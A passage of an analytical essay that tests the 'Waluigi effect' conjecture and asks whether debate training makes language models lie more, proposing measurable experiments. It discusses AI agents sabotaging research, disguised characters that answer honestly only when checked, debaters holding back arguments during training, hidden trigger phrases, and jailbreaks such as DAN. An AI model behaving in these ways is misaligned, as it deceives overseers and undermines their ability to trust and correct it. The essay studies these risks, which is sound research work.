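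Suppose that before debate training, a certain request in ordinary chat produces a lie once in 4,096 attempts, which corresponds to 12 bits. If debate training lowers this to 10 bits, the request produces a lie once in 1,024 attempts. Lies are then four times as likely, but a test with a few hundred questions would probably not detect the change. A user who kept repeating the request would get a lie in about a quarter as many attempts on average.

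Leakage could also make a model lie more convincingly without making it lie more often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model lies in 2% of conversations both before and after debate training, but listeners believe 50% of its lies after training instead of 30%. Successful deception then rises from 0.6% to 1% of conversations.

Premise 4 makes this second kind of leakage plausible. *SPIRAL* found that skills learned in competitive games can carry over to other tasks. It trained a model with four billion parameters on noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, a three-card game in which bluffing is a useful strategy. The model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, without any training on similar problems. But those benchmarks test mathematics, science and general knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether a habit of bluffing would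 also carry over.

Skills shared between the two sides can also favour honesty. A network that has learned which false arguments persuade a judge can use that knowledge to expose them, and training rewards it for doing so when it plays the other side. Some kinds of narrow training on bad behaviour do lead to bad behaviour on unrelated prompts, but none of the premises shows that debate training does this.

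### The hope that debate teaches honesty

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described how the same kind of training might make a system honest. They outlined a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their imagined system is an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. It works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

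During training, the agent plays both sides of a debate game. The sketch has in mind a version called prover–estimator debate, in which one player breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other gives each of them a probability of being true. Neither player has to defend a false answer, so premise 3 does not apply by design. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the players close to the best strategies available to them (an approximate equilibrium).
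2. At that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an inverse character that answers correctly whenever anyone is checking would count as honest for as long as the checks continued. Their solution is to keep the agent's answers and actions subject to debate while it is in use, and to have the developers regularly retrain it with the same reward. This leaves little room for leakage, because the agent does hardly any work outside debate. The solution doesn't cover a chatbot that developers train by debate and then release without further debates. It also doesn't cover settings in which one or two bad actions could be disastrous, since retraining would come too late.

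The fourth claim also depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. A careless agent would make about one error per run and would almost never reach ten. A disguised inverse could have the same average error rate but behave perfectly in 90 runs out of 100 and take ten bad actions in each of the others. Buhl and colleagues recognise that errors might be coordinated, and they assume that each does as much damage as possible. But a low error rate rules out sabotage only if it holds within each run, which an average over many runs would not guarantee.

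The second claim, that the game rewards correct answers, needs several assumptions. People's judgments, or a model's imitation of them, must reward correct answers reliably, without consistent biases that a debater could exploit. The game must also prevent debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. The claim also assumes stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the overall result. If stability fails, prover–estimator debate is less useful because it returns no answer, but it doesn't return a false one.

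The first claim depends on what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the players are not avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward. A model might hold back a good counterargument so that training doesn't reinforce it. This is especially concerning when one network plays both sides, because a disguised inverse could argue weakly against its own false claims. One proposed check is to train the second player further while the first stays fixed. If the first player's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against such behaviour. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to obtain robust guarantees and that nobody can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

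The hope and the worry both depend on how often false answers win. If the assumptions hold and training reaches the equilibrium, false answers seldom win, and the model gets little reward for defending them. But if judges are consistently biased on some class of questions, false answers to those questions keep winning, and further training makes the model better at defending them.

One experiment suggests that the equilibrium may be hard to reach. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play prover–estimator debate about long reading passages, starting with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Instead of becoming reliably truthful, the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They argue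 that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, though it is hard to be sure with models this small. The result counts against the first claim of the safety case, but the two players had separate copies of the weights, so the experiment cannot show whether practice in one role changes how a model behaves in the other.

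## Whether a model drifts towards the opposite character during a conversation

The claim that a model drifts towards the opposite character rests on a conjecture in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that inverse characters are "attractor states", which a system tends to enter and then stays in. If that is right, an honest debater becomes less reliable the longer it talks, even if debate training did no damage.

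Nardo argued that a deceiver can imitate an honest character, but an honest character never imitates a deceiver. If Bob says he hates croissants, he may be sincere or may secretly love them. Declaring his love of croissants would permanently rule out the sincere hater, but nothing he says could rule out the secret lover, who can say everything a sincere hater says. Since the declaration could come at any point, Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation will eventually contain it.

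Nardo linked this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence a speaker's words give, on average, for that speaker over another. Suppose Luigi always says A, while Waluigi says A or B with equal chance. Luigi is twice as likely to say A, so when he speaks, the evidence for him grows by one bit per turn. When Waluigi speaks, he says B half the time, which Luigi never does, so the average evidence for him is infinite. This asymmetry is in how quickly a listener could identify each speaker, not in how often each one appears.

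### The Sydney conversations

Nardo's observational evidence came from Microsoft's Bing Chat, codenamed Sydney. In February 2023, users posted conversations in which it became rude or rebellious, including one that began with a question about when *Avatar* was showing. Nardo cited a list of these conversations and observed that the chatbot switched from polite to rude but never back. This would be expected if polite people are always polite and rude people are only sometimes rude, because a polite reply would then never rule out the rude character.

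The list was a collection of Bing behaving badly, so it may have underrepresented conversations in which the chatbot recovered. Nobody knew the real numbers, but suppose the chatbot turned rude in 1,000 conversations and recovered in 700 of them, and that users posted 10% of the conversations that stayed rude but only 1% of those that recovered. Readers would see 30 conversations without a recovery and 7 with one, although most had recovered.

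Commenters also reported that models sometimes returned to their normal behaviour. One found that Bing sometimes went back to stock replies, such as apologising that it didn't know how to discuss a topic, and needed coaxing to misbehave again. The same commenter noted that the user in the *Avatar* conversation never tried to steer Bing back. Two commenters tried Nardo's jailbreak on ChatGPT, got one forbidden answer, and then saw the model return to its usual manner. If long conversations tended to go wrong, Microsoft's limit of six replies per conversation would have helped, whether the model was moving to the opposite character or deteriorating in some other way.

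### Why a perfect predictor would not drift

The main objection in the comments was mathematical. Take the Luigi who always says A and the Waluigi who says A or B with equal chance, and give them equal weight at the start. After n A's in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(Waluigi) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

The probability that the speaker is Waluigi is 1/3 after one A, 1/33 after five and 1/1,025 after ten. The chance of a B on the next turn is half of that, so it also shrinks quickly. The chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, because there was a 50% chance that the speaker was Luigi. Nardo assumed that a small chance at every turn must add up to certainty, which is false when the chance falls fast enough.

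The objection applies to other characters too. If a model updates perfectly and generates the text itself, each character's weight is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. At the first turn, Waluigi's weight is 1/2. There is a 1/4 chance of a B, which raises it to 1, and a 3/4 chance of an A, which lowers it to 1/3. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, so occasional large moves towards Waluigi balance frequent small moves towards Luigi. A user's lines can still push the weights either way, because the model doesn't generate them.

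Nardo accepted the objection and called the original argument "sloppy". A weaker description remained, in which Luigi's weight grows slowly and reversibly while Waluigi's can jump to 100% at once.

### The reply from limited memory

Several commenters tried to rescue the conjecture by pointing out that a language model can process only a limited amount of text, its context window, so older evidence drops out. If the window holds ten turns, Waluigi's weight can never fall below 1/1,025, however many A's came before. Once the window is full of A's, the chance of a B is 1/2,050 on every turn, and the chance of having seen at least one reaches 50% after about 1,420 more turns.

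This takes much longer with longer windows, but only if Waluigi reveals himself often. The table shows how many turns it takes to reach even odds when Waluigi says B half the time and when he says it in 1% of turns. As before, the two characters start with equal weight and the window starts full of A's.

| Turns in the window | Waluigi says B in 50% of turns | Waluigi says B in 1% of turns |
|---|---|---|
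| 10 | 1,420 | 146 |
| 20 | 1.45 million | 154 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 258 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 1.6 million |

Ten A's are strong evidence against a Waluigi who says B half the time, but almost no evidence against one who says B once in a hundred turns. For any window length, the Waluigi who says B about once per window emerges soonest, because the window then often contains no B to count against him. With a window of 1,000 turns, a Waluigi who says B once in about 780 turns reaches even odds after roughly 2,500 turns. A longer window therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

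These times also depend on the starting weights, which depend on how common disguised villains are in the training text. If that last Waluigi began with one thousandth of Luigi's weight, the two would take about two million turns to reach even odds.

Limited memory also lets Luigi come back. A Waluigi who keeps choosing between A and B at random will eventually say ten A's in a row, which leaves no B in a ten-turn window. This takes 2,046 turns on average, while the average wait for a B from a window full of A's is 2,050 turns. The model would therefore spend about half its time with a B in its window and half without, and would not drift towards either character. The commenter who proposed the ten-turn window made the switch permanent by assuming that Waluigi says only B once he has revealed himself, since he has no more reason to pretend. But in Nardo's explanation of the Sydney conversations,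 rude characters are still polite some of the time, which would allow a return.

Nardo developed the argument about memory in a follow-up post of March 2023, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*. The post treats a model with a finite context window as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state, which here is the text in the window. A simple chain shows how a one-way switch could happen. Suppose normal text leads to more normal text 99% of the time and to unusual text 1% of the time, while unusual text always leads to more unusual text. The chance that the model has switched is then about 50% after 69 steps and over 99% after 500. This result depends on the assumption that unusual text never leads back to normal text.

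A reader of the follow-up post pointed out that the outcome also depends on which text drops out of the model's context window. If the first token marks the speaker as Luigi and always stays in the window, the model can remain Luigi indefinitely. A chatbot's system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, can have the same effect if the software never removes it.

In the comments on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo conceded that a switch to Waluigi is not inevitable, because a model can get stuck in other ways first, such as repeating one word forever. Another commenter thought endless repetition made up the vast majority of these cases. One reader suspected that limited memory couldn't fully explain the switches, because reported switches seemed to come too early in the conversation. Another had never seen a switch and thought the early examples were cherry-picked.

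Nardo's view that each Waluigi left after training has its own trigger phrase also weakens the drift claim. A Waluigi that appears only after a particular phrase won't appear in a conversation without that phrase.

### Villains who turn good

The conjecture also depends on a revealed villain staying a villain. Commenters objected that fiction has many good characters who pretend to be bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*, and many villains who reform. One suggested that a user could return Sydney to its friendly character by congratulating it on having fooled its creators into thinking it was hostile. Nardo replied that the mixture includes characters who only pretend to be bad, but that they probably have little weight.

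Another commenter doubted that many stories begin with only a villain and end with his redemption, and asked for three examples. A reader offered several, including *Megamind* and Gru from *Despicable Me*. In an informal test, a commenter had OpenAI's chat model continue the story of an AI called VAUNT, which frequently took over the world by force. In about half of the runs, VAUNT became benevolent at around the thirtieth event.

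One commenter suggested a more careful version of the conjecture that allows for this. Luigi's weight might level off at, say, 0.8, because fresh evidence of sincerity becomes harder to find. A single villainous line would then raise Waluigi's weight to 0.95, since the sudden reveal is a common plot. Returning to Luigi would require a plot in which a character goes from good to bad to good, which is rarer. But once the first good stretch had left the context window, an ordinary redemption story would be enough. The direction of drift would then depend on how often each plot occurs in the training data, and a model trained mostly on redemption stories should drift towards Luigi.

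### Whether false answers lead to more false answers

In spring 2023, a LessWrong user tested a related prediction, that a model which has given false answers will give more of them. In the first experiment, each prompt contained between 0 and 1,024 false sums of single digits, such as "1+3=7", followed by an unfinished sum for GPT-4 to complete. Across 100 prompts at each length, the number of wrong completions rose up to 32 false sums, then fell, then rose again, but never exceeded 38. A reader who had seen a thousand false sums would surely expect another, so the model was following the pattern much less closely than simulator theory suggests.

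The experimenter then preregistered a second study, with GPT-3.5. The model had to choose between two words, as in "Apples are (red/blue)", after a conversation containing zero to ten wrong answers. The study compared ten system prompts and collected 10,650 responses. In the first results, wrong answers stayed below 15% unless the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, and the experimenter took this as strong evidence against simulator theory.

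These results came from a bug in the code, which had labelled the earlier wrong answers as system messages instead of the model's own replies. With the labels corrected, the model gave almost no wrong answers under seven of the ten prompts after one or two earlier mistakes, but the rate then rose steadily to between 60% and 70% after ten. Under two prompts, the rate rose much faster, to over 90% by the fourth mistake. One told the model to be consistent with its earlier answers, and the other told it to choose between being a Luigi, who always answers correctly, and a Waluigi, who never does. Telling the model that it had an IQ of 1,000 made no clear difference.

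The corrected study supports the idea that a model infers what kind of speaker it is playing from what that speaker has said. The bug adds support, because the same wrong answers had little effect when they appeared under another label. But the results are evidence against a collapse into the opposite character after a single line, since one wrong answer made no measurable difference for most prompts. A model that made an occasional mistake would probably go on answering correctly.

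The study also didn't test whether drift goes in only one direction. The experimenter planted the wrong answers and asked the model for only one more answer, so the model had no chance to start a run of mistakes or recover from one. A direct test would follow the planted mistakes with correct answers and count how many it took to restore the model's accuracy.

Later work found a similar effect in longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors, still visible in its context, make further errors more likely. Asking the model to check its own work didn't fully fix the problem. Showing it only the most recent turns helped a great deal, at least with Google's Gemma 3 12B on a task that needed no older information. Nardo argues that forgetting lets Waluigi return, but here it helped the model recover by removing the evidence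 of past failures. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning didn't depend on model size, and it disappeared when models reasoned before answering. That makes it hard to describe as a permanent change of character. The errors were also simple bookkeeping mistakes that showed no sign of deceit.

### Where characters drift in long conversations

Researchers have since measured persona drift, the gradual movement of a model away from the character it started with. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause, which is that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation gets longer. This would explain why a character fades, but not why it would turn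 into its opposite.

In most of the measurements, a model that is assigned a character gradually returns to its default behaviour. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) gave models characters to play and tested their personalities as the dialogue went on. The models' scores moved away from those of the assigned character and towards the scores of the same model with no character assigned. The dialogues fitted easily within the context window, so the models still had the character's description.

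Unpleasant characters are a better test of Nardo's conjecture, because their opposite is close to the ordinary helpful assistant. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) assigned sarcastic and cold characters to three models for 100 turns. The cold character used more empathic language over time, and both characters converged on the model's usual behaviour. A return to the default explains this result as well as the fading of other characters, so the cold character's growing empathy need not mean that it turned into its opposite. The change also runs from bad to good, which should not happen if the drift claim is true.

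The default assistant can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* measured this along a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. Another model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of topic. The three models tested stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in those about emotional problems or AI self-awareness. This is the best evidence here that a well-behaved character can drift without a deliberate jailbreak. However, a model that moves away from the assistant could become a mystic or a sympathetic friend as easily as a villain, and the dependence on topic suggests that the user's messages cause much of the drift.

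Models may still drift in long coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on such sessions and found drift in answers to questions about identity and manner, but almost none in answers to plain factual questions. Compaction, in which software replaces the older conversation with a summary, didn't reliably reset the drift. In the comparison of all 23, the models read a session another model had produced, so the results don't show how far each would drift in its own session.

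These results fit a different kind of attractor from Nardo's. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes an argument that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. For a chatbot, that would usually be the assistant. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that agents could revert to the default assistant when their assigned character was no longer in the system-level instructions, even though it still appeared in the conversation. This also supports the suggestion that a permanent instruction can keep a model in character.

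In a debate, the same tendency would pull a model assigned to argue for a false answer back towards its usual honesty, perhaps making it concede or change its approach. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* also cites a finding that instructions encouraging debate made characters less stable when several models talked together. However, if training reinforced the dishonest debater more strongly than any other character, the model could drift towards dishonesty instead.

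False statements already in the debate could also contribute to drift. The bug in the 2023 study suggests that a debater's own falsehoods would affect its next speech more than its opponent's would, even if the same network wrote both, because the prompt labels the debaters as different speakers. But a new conversation starts with none of this text in the context window, so drift within a debate can't by itself cause the claimed leakage of dishonesty into later conversations. For that to happen, training would have to change the weights.

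## The charge that the claim cannot be tested, and how it could be

Researchers could measure persona drift because they had decided in advance what would count as drift. The 2023 discussion of the Waluigi effect mostly lacked such a criterion. Under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, one commenter asked for specific, testable hypotheses, and another wished that phrases such as "attractor states" came with a theory precise enough to yield predictions. Some of Nardo's replies made the theory harder to test, because they allowed it to explain a model's good behaviour as easily as its bad behaviour.

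### Good behaviour as a disguise

A commenter who had jailbroken ChatGPT took its later refusals as evidence that chatbots don't stay in the Waluigi state. Nardo replied that RLHF had given ChatGPT one circuit (a part of the network with a particular job) that detects improper questions and another that makes it break character. Nardo then asked why the refusal should come from a Luigi and not from a deceptive Waluigi. On that reading, a Waluigi could give either a forbidden answer or a refusal, so neither reply can be evidence that the chatbot has left the Waluigi state.

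The commenter was about 90% confident that the character was not a deceptive Waluigi. Their reasons were that simpler explanations deserve more weight, that a sincere character should take less computation than one that is pretending, and that nearly everything ChatGPT did looked like what a helpful assistant would do. Another reader asked whether anyone had found the two circuits. A third thought the explanation was plausible but could not be tested while OpenAI restricted access to its models. Access is less of an obstacle now because outsiders can download and retrain instruction-tuned models, such as the version of Llama 3 that Arnesen and colleagues trained to debate.

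Under probability theory, if bad behaviour is evidence for a hidden Waluigi, good behaviour must be evidence against one, though perhaps very weak. Suppose that a model with a hidden Waluigi misbehaves in 2% of conversations and a model without one in 0.5%. One bad conversation multiplies the odds of a Waluigi by four, while one good conversation lowers them by only 1.5%. But 200 good conversations in a row lower them by a factor of about 21. Good behaviour is uninformative only if the Waluigi never misbehaves while observed, in which case observers will never see evidence for it either.

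Nardo's double agents, characters who only pretend to be bad, can explain a chatbot that misbehaves and then reforms. Nardo added triple agents, quadruple agents and so on, and guessed that all of them have little weight. If that guess is wrong, some agent fits any record of behaviour. Twenty conversations, each either good or bad, can produce 2²⁰ different records, or about a million. A theory that spreads its probability evenly over all of them gives the actual record a chance of about one in a million, the same as coin tosses would.

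Nardo gave a similar explanation when a commenter tried to extend the jailbreak and failed. Nardo said the same plot device rarely occurs twice on one page, so the model had stopped treating the text as ordinary fiction. Nardo admitted the reason was hard to put into words and added, "I might be overfitting here." The explanation may be correct, but it would have been better evidence if Nardo had published it before the attempt.

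### Choosing the opposite afterwards

An experimenter who can decide what counts as a trait's opposite after seeing the results will find opposites too often. The LessWrong reply of September 2023 disputed that every trait has a single exact opposite, and Nardo's examples show how much choice this leaves. Nardo called DAN, a popular jailbreak character whose name stands for "Do Anything Now", "the perfect waluigi" to ChatGPT. A commenter pointed out that DAN is still friendly and informative and differs from ChatGPT mainly in having fewer restrictions. DAN therefore counts as ChatGPT's opposite only if obedience is the trait being compared.

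An inverse character may have one or more traits reversed, so the five traits in Nardo's profile of ChatGPT allow 2⁵ − 1 = 31 inverses. Even if an experimenter tests each trait only once, with independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one trait appears to have reversed when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The experimenter can address this by naming the trait and its opposite before the test. For truthfulness, the experimenter would specify whether they are looking for a consistent liar, a careless speaker or an advocate.

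### More than one way to divide a model into characters

Nardo raised a deeper problem in the comments, while describing a forthcoming chapter on simulator theory. The same output can come from many different mixtures of characters, and Nardo wrote that this makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". The chapter was to compare possible solutions by analogy with quantum mechanics, where physicists can also write one state as a superposition in more than one way.

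In the earlier example, an honest character gives false answers 5% of the time and a liar gives them 60% of the time. At least two other sets of characters produce exactly the same probabilities for a run of ten answers, which makes the claim hard to test.

| Characters in the mixture | Number of characters | Weight of the liar |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker whose accuracy depends on the answers so far | 1 | There is no liar |
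| An honest character and a liar | 2 | 10% |
| One scripted speaker for each possible run of answers | 1,024 | 0.06%, for the speaker who always answers falsely |

In every case, the chance of ten false answers in a row is about 0.06%. No one could tell from the model's answers which row is right. Unless something determines which division is correct, the weight of the liar is undefined. A researcher could choose one arbitrarily or accept them all, but accepting them all would be trivial because any predictor of text is a mixture of scripted speakers.

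Under a stricter definition, in which every character gives false answers at its own fixed rate, the probabilities of long runs of answers would determine the weights. But this definition excludes the disguised liar, the character in dispute, because he tells the truth until he reveals himself and so has no fixed rate.

The problem also has practical consequences. One commenter proposed making a chatbot safer by favouring words that Luigi was likely to say and Waluigi was not. Nardo answered that the hard part was extracting either character's probabilities from GPT-4. Another saw no use for the idea of superposition without access to the network's neurons, because outsiders see only the words it produces.

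This form of the charge defeats any claim about how much of a model "is" Waluigi, including the claim that RLHF leaves his weight unchanged. It does not affect claims about what a model writes after a given prompt, because all the divisions agree on those.

### More capable models are easier to steer

Even a clear rise in bad behaviour could come from gains in capability, which a commenter had offered as another explanation for jailbreaks. Longer pretraining helps a model understand subtle language, and fine-tuning makes it respond to simpler prompts. Both should make strange prompts more effective. A model that has become better at playing a liar on request may also have become better at playing other characters, such as a pirate.

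Testing the same model before and after fine-tuning removes differences in pretraining, but not the general improvement in following instructions. An experimenter can estimate that improvement with an unrelated trait. Let L be the elicitation cost of a lie in bits and U the cost of the unrelated trait, with 0 for the model before training and 1 for the model after it. The part of the change specific to lying is

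D = (L₀ − L₁) − (U₀ − U₁)

Suppose training lowers the number of bits needed to make the model lie from 12 to 7, and the number needed to make it talk like a pirate from 12 to 9. Then D = 5 − 3 = 2 bits, so lies have become four times as easy to obtain beyond what general steerability explains. If the number for pirate talk also fell to 7, D would be zero, and the experiment would not support the Waluigi effect even though lies had become 32 times as easy to obtain.

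### What can be said in the theory's defence

Nardo considered leaving out the mathematical terms because they suggested a rigour that the post did not have, but kept them in the hope that readers would interpret them loosely. That is a fair reason to keep the terms, but a loosely worded argument can't support the post's conclusion that, if the theory is correct, RLHF is "an irreparably inadequate solution" to AI alignment. A commenter called that conclusion extreme.

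A frame can also be useful before it makes predictions. The commenter who wished for a precise theory thought the post's best possible result might be to make people want one. The post did lead to experiments, including the preregistered study of false answers in spring 2023. Someone in the same comments conjectured that training for good behaviour might strengthen a mechanism with an unused bad half, and noted that experiments might prove this false.

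The best defence is that Nardo's definition compares a model before and after training, and experimenters can measure how hard a behaviour is to elicit at both points. They could count how many examples of the behaviour a model needs before it shows it reliably. Krasheninnikov (2024), in *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, reported a test of this kind on models fine-tuned to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A few demonstrations of capable behaviour were enough to unlock the hidden ability without the password. In a test of the Waluigi effect, the demonstrations would be lies. If a base model needed 200 of them and the same model needed only 50 after truthfulness training, the training would have made lying four times as easy to elicit by this measure.

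A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* asked for roughly this experiment, writing that Nardo should register predictions in advance and then blind-test various base and fine-tuned models. Registration would fix the trait, its opposite and the measure before testing begins. Whoever writes the prompts and scores the replies should not know which model is being tested, because someone who expects the fine-tuned model to turn bad may try harder to make it do so. Every model should also get the same number of attempts.

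The same commenter doubted that RLHF would make the opposite behaviour more likely. Raters usually compare two replies that differ in how much of the wanted trait they show, so training rarely includes the real opposite. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately provoke bad behaviour, supplies such examples. If exposure to the opposite is what matters, lying should become easier to elicit after training that includes red-teaming, but not after training without it.

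Other comments suggest rough tests that could distinguish between Nardo's explanations. One commenter asked how much of the effect comes from stories about good and evil and how much from the ease of defining opposites. Training a model towards a morally neutral trait, such as brevity, could help answer this. The description-length argument implies that long-winded replies should then become easier to elicit, while stories about villains give no reason to expect this. Another commenter asked whether jailbreaks would fail on a model that had never been trained on fiction with such plots. If they worked equally well, that would count against the explanation from stories.

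### Predictions that could fail

Each of the four claims becomes testable once it refers to behaviour.

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap-inverse | After truthfulness training, lies cost less to elicit than before, by more than an unrelated trait does | The cost of lies stays the same or rises relative to the unrelated trait |
| Drift | In long conversations without steering, switches from the wanted character to its inverse are more frequent than switches back | A model started as the inverse returns at least as often as a model started as the wanted character departs |
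| Survival | After training on human approval, the inverse still appears when the text suggests that nobody is checking | Training reduces the inverse equally whether or not the text suggests that someone is checking |
| Leakage | A model trained on both sides of a debate lies more outside debate than one trained only on the honest side | The two models lie equally often, to within a margin fixed in advance |

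The charge doesn't defeat the claim that training a model towards a behaviour makes the opposite easier to bring out, but it rules out some of the evidence offered on either side. A successful jailbreak of one chatbot doesn't support the claim, because it doesn't show how hard the same behaviour was to bring out before training. A lower rate of bad behaviour doesn't refute the claim either. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a 2025 experiment in which a base model exploited flaws in its scoring less often after training on documents saying that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, does not do this. That result counts against a simple version of the explanation from rules, under which writing down a prohibition should make violations more common. It doesn't show whether the behaviour became harder to bring out deliberately.

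The drift claim can be tested if it is stated as a rate, and the persona measurements already count against it. The original claim was that a long enough conversation will eventually produce a Waluigi. No finite conversation could refute that, because a defender can always ask for a longer one. Several commenters proposed training a model to be harmful and watching whether it flips, which would be a good test of whether drift favours one direction. If bad characters turned good as readily as good ones turned bad, there would be no special attraction towards Waluigis.

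The charge is most damaging to the survival claim. If each remaining Waluigi has its own trigger phrase, as Nardo thought, nobody can try them all. The prediction in the table tests only one kind of trigger, signs that nobody is checking, so a defender could always suppose that the real trigger was something else. An experimenter can still make this defence less plausible by planting a dishonest character behind a known phrase, much as Krasheninnikov hid an ability behind a password. The experimenter can then measure how often a search finds the character without being given the phrase. Suppose the search finds 90% of planted characters and gives false alarms on 10% of clean models. If it then found nothing in an ordinary chatbot, the odds of a hidden character would fall by a factor of nine. They would fall by less if naturally arising characters are better hidden than planted ones.

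The charge hardly applies to the leakage claim, which compares how often models lie and does not require dividing them into characters. The leakage claim is also the one that matters most for debate training.

### An experiment on debate training

A decisive experiment would add a third copy of the model to the earlier comparison between a copy trained only on the honest side of debates and a copy trained on both sides. The third copy would train for the same length of time on an unrelated task, such as summarising articles. Training of equal length can still change models by different amounts, so all three would need the same KL budget, a limit on how far training may move a model's output probabilities from those of the starting model.

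It would be better for the honest-only model to debate a separate copy trained on the false side than a fixed opponent. A fixed opponent would be simpler, but the model trained on both sides faces one that keeps improving, and this difference could affect the result. With a separate copy, what the opponent learns would stay out of the honest model's weights. The copy would also provide a fourth comparison without extra training, a model trained only to defend false answers. To keep the amount of training equal, the honest-only model would take part in twice as many debates, because it learns from only one of the two speakers in each.

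The test would be run outside debate, with each question in two versions. A neutral version would establish what the model believes, and the other would give it a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it to play a salesman with a faulty product. A false answer would count as a lie only if the model had answered the neutral version correctly. Some questions should ask the model to check its own earlier work, since an advocate might pass all the others. The experimenter would also measure how hard it is to get the model to lie, and how hard it is to bring out an unrelated trait, such as talking like a pirate, to check whether the model is easy to steer in general.

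Suppose the starting model lies in response to 5% of the questions. These invented results show how the experiment could distinguish the possible causes.

| Honest side only | Both sides | Unrelated task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 5% | Practice on the false side leaks |
| 8% | 8% | 5% | Learning to debate is enough, even on the honest side |
| 8% | 8% | 8% | Any further training has this effect |
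| 2% | 5% | 5% | Debating honestly improves honesty, and practice on the false side cancels the gain |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | Debate training has no effect of this size |

The result in the second row would fit both the cheap-inverse claim and a general habit of arguing to win. Training another model to give truthful answers without debating could distinguish between these explanations. The fourth row shows why comparing only with the starting model is not enough. Training on both sides would seem harmless by that comparison, but the developer would have missed an improvement that honest-only training provides.

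To tell a lying rate of 5% from one of 8%, the experiment needs about this many questions for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference. If both models lied 5% of the time, asking each 1,055 questions would typically estimate the difference between them to within 1.9 percentage points. That would be enough to rule out a rise of three points, which a non-significant result alone would not do.

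If the experimenter makes two main comparisons (both-sides training against honest-only training, and honest-only training against the unrelated task), a standard correction for the extra chance of a false alarm raises the number to about 1,280. Subtracting the change in an unrelated trait adds noise, so if that trait also appears about 5% of the time, a single comparison needs about 1,880 questions of each kind. Detecting a rise in rare lies, from one in 4,096 attempts to one in 1,024, would take roughly 18,000 attempts per model.

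Extra questions can't correct for differences between training runs. Two models trained in the same way will not lie equally often, so a difference between one model trained on debate and one trained another way could come from this variation. If lying rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a single run of each kind of training can't give 80% power to detect a difference of three points, however many questions are used. Four runs of each kind, with about 470 questions per run, would be enough.

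## Two mathematical versions, from 2023 and 2025

Two groups of researchers have tried to derive something like the Waluigi effect mathematically, without first finding characters inside a real network. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* how much text a user needs to bring out behaviour that a model rarely shows. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026, first circulated in September 2025) argued in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that strengthening a good character also strengthens its opposite. The two results depend on different assumptions about how characters combine.

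### Good and bad behaviour as a weighted sum

Wolf and colleagues split a model's output into a well-behaved part, P₊, and an ill-behaved part, P₋:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The number α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model receives a prompt. This is the mixture formula with the characters sorted into two groups. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a true score for a given behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They judge a model by the average score of the sentences it writes.

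Any model can be split this way mathematically, but the theorem also requires the two parts to be distinguishable. Suppose the ill-behaved part generates a text, and each sentence's probability under P₋ is divided by its probability under P₊. The parts are β-distinguishable if the natural logarithm of this ratio averages more than β per sentence, however long the text already is. With β = 2, a typical sentence multiplies the odds that the ill-behaved part generated the text by at least e², or about 7.4.

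The theorem also requires the ill-behaved part to have an average score no higher than some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Under these conditions, some prompt of

n = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences lowers the whole model's average score to within ε of γ, or below it. The logarithms are natural ones. The table gives n for ε = 0.01, rounded up to whole sentences.

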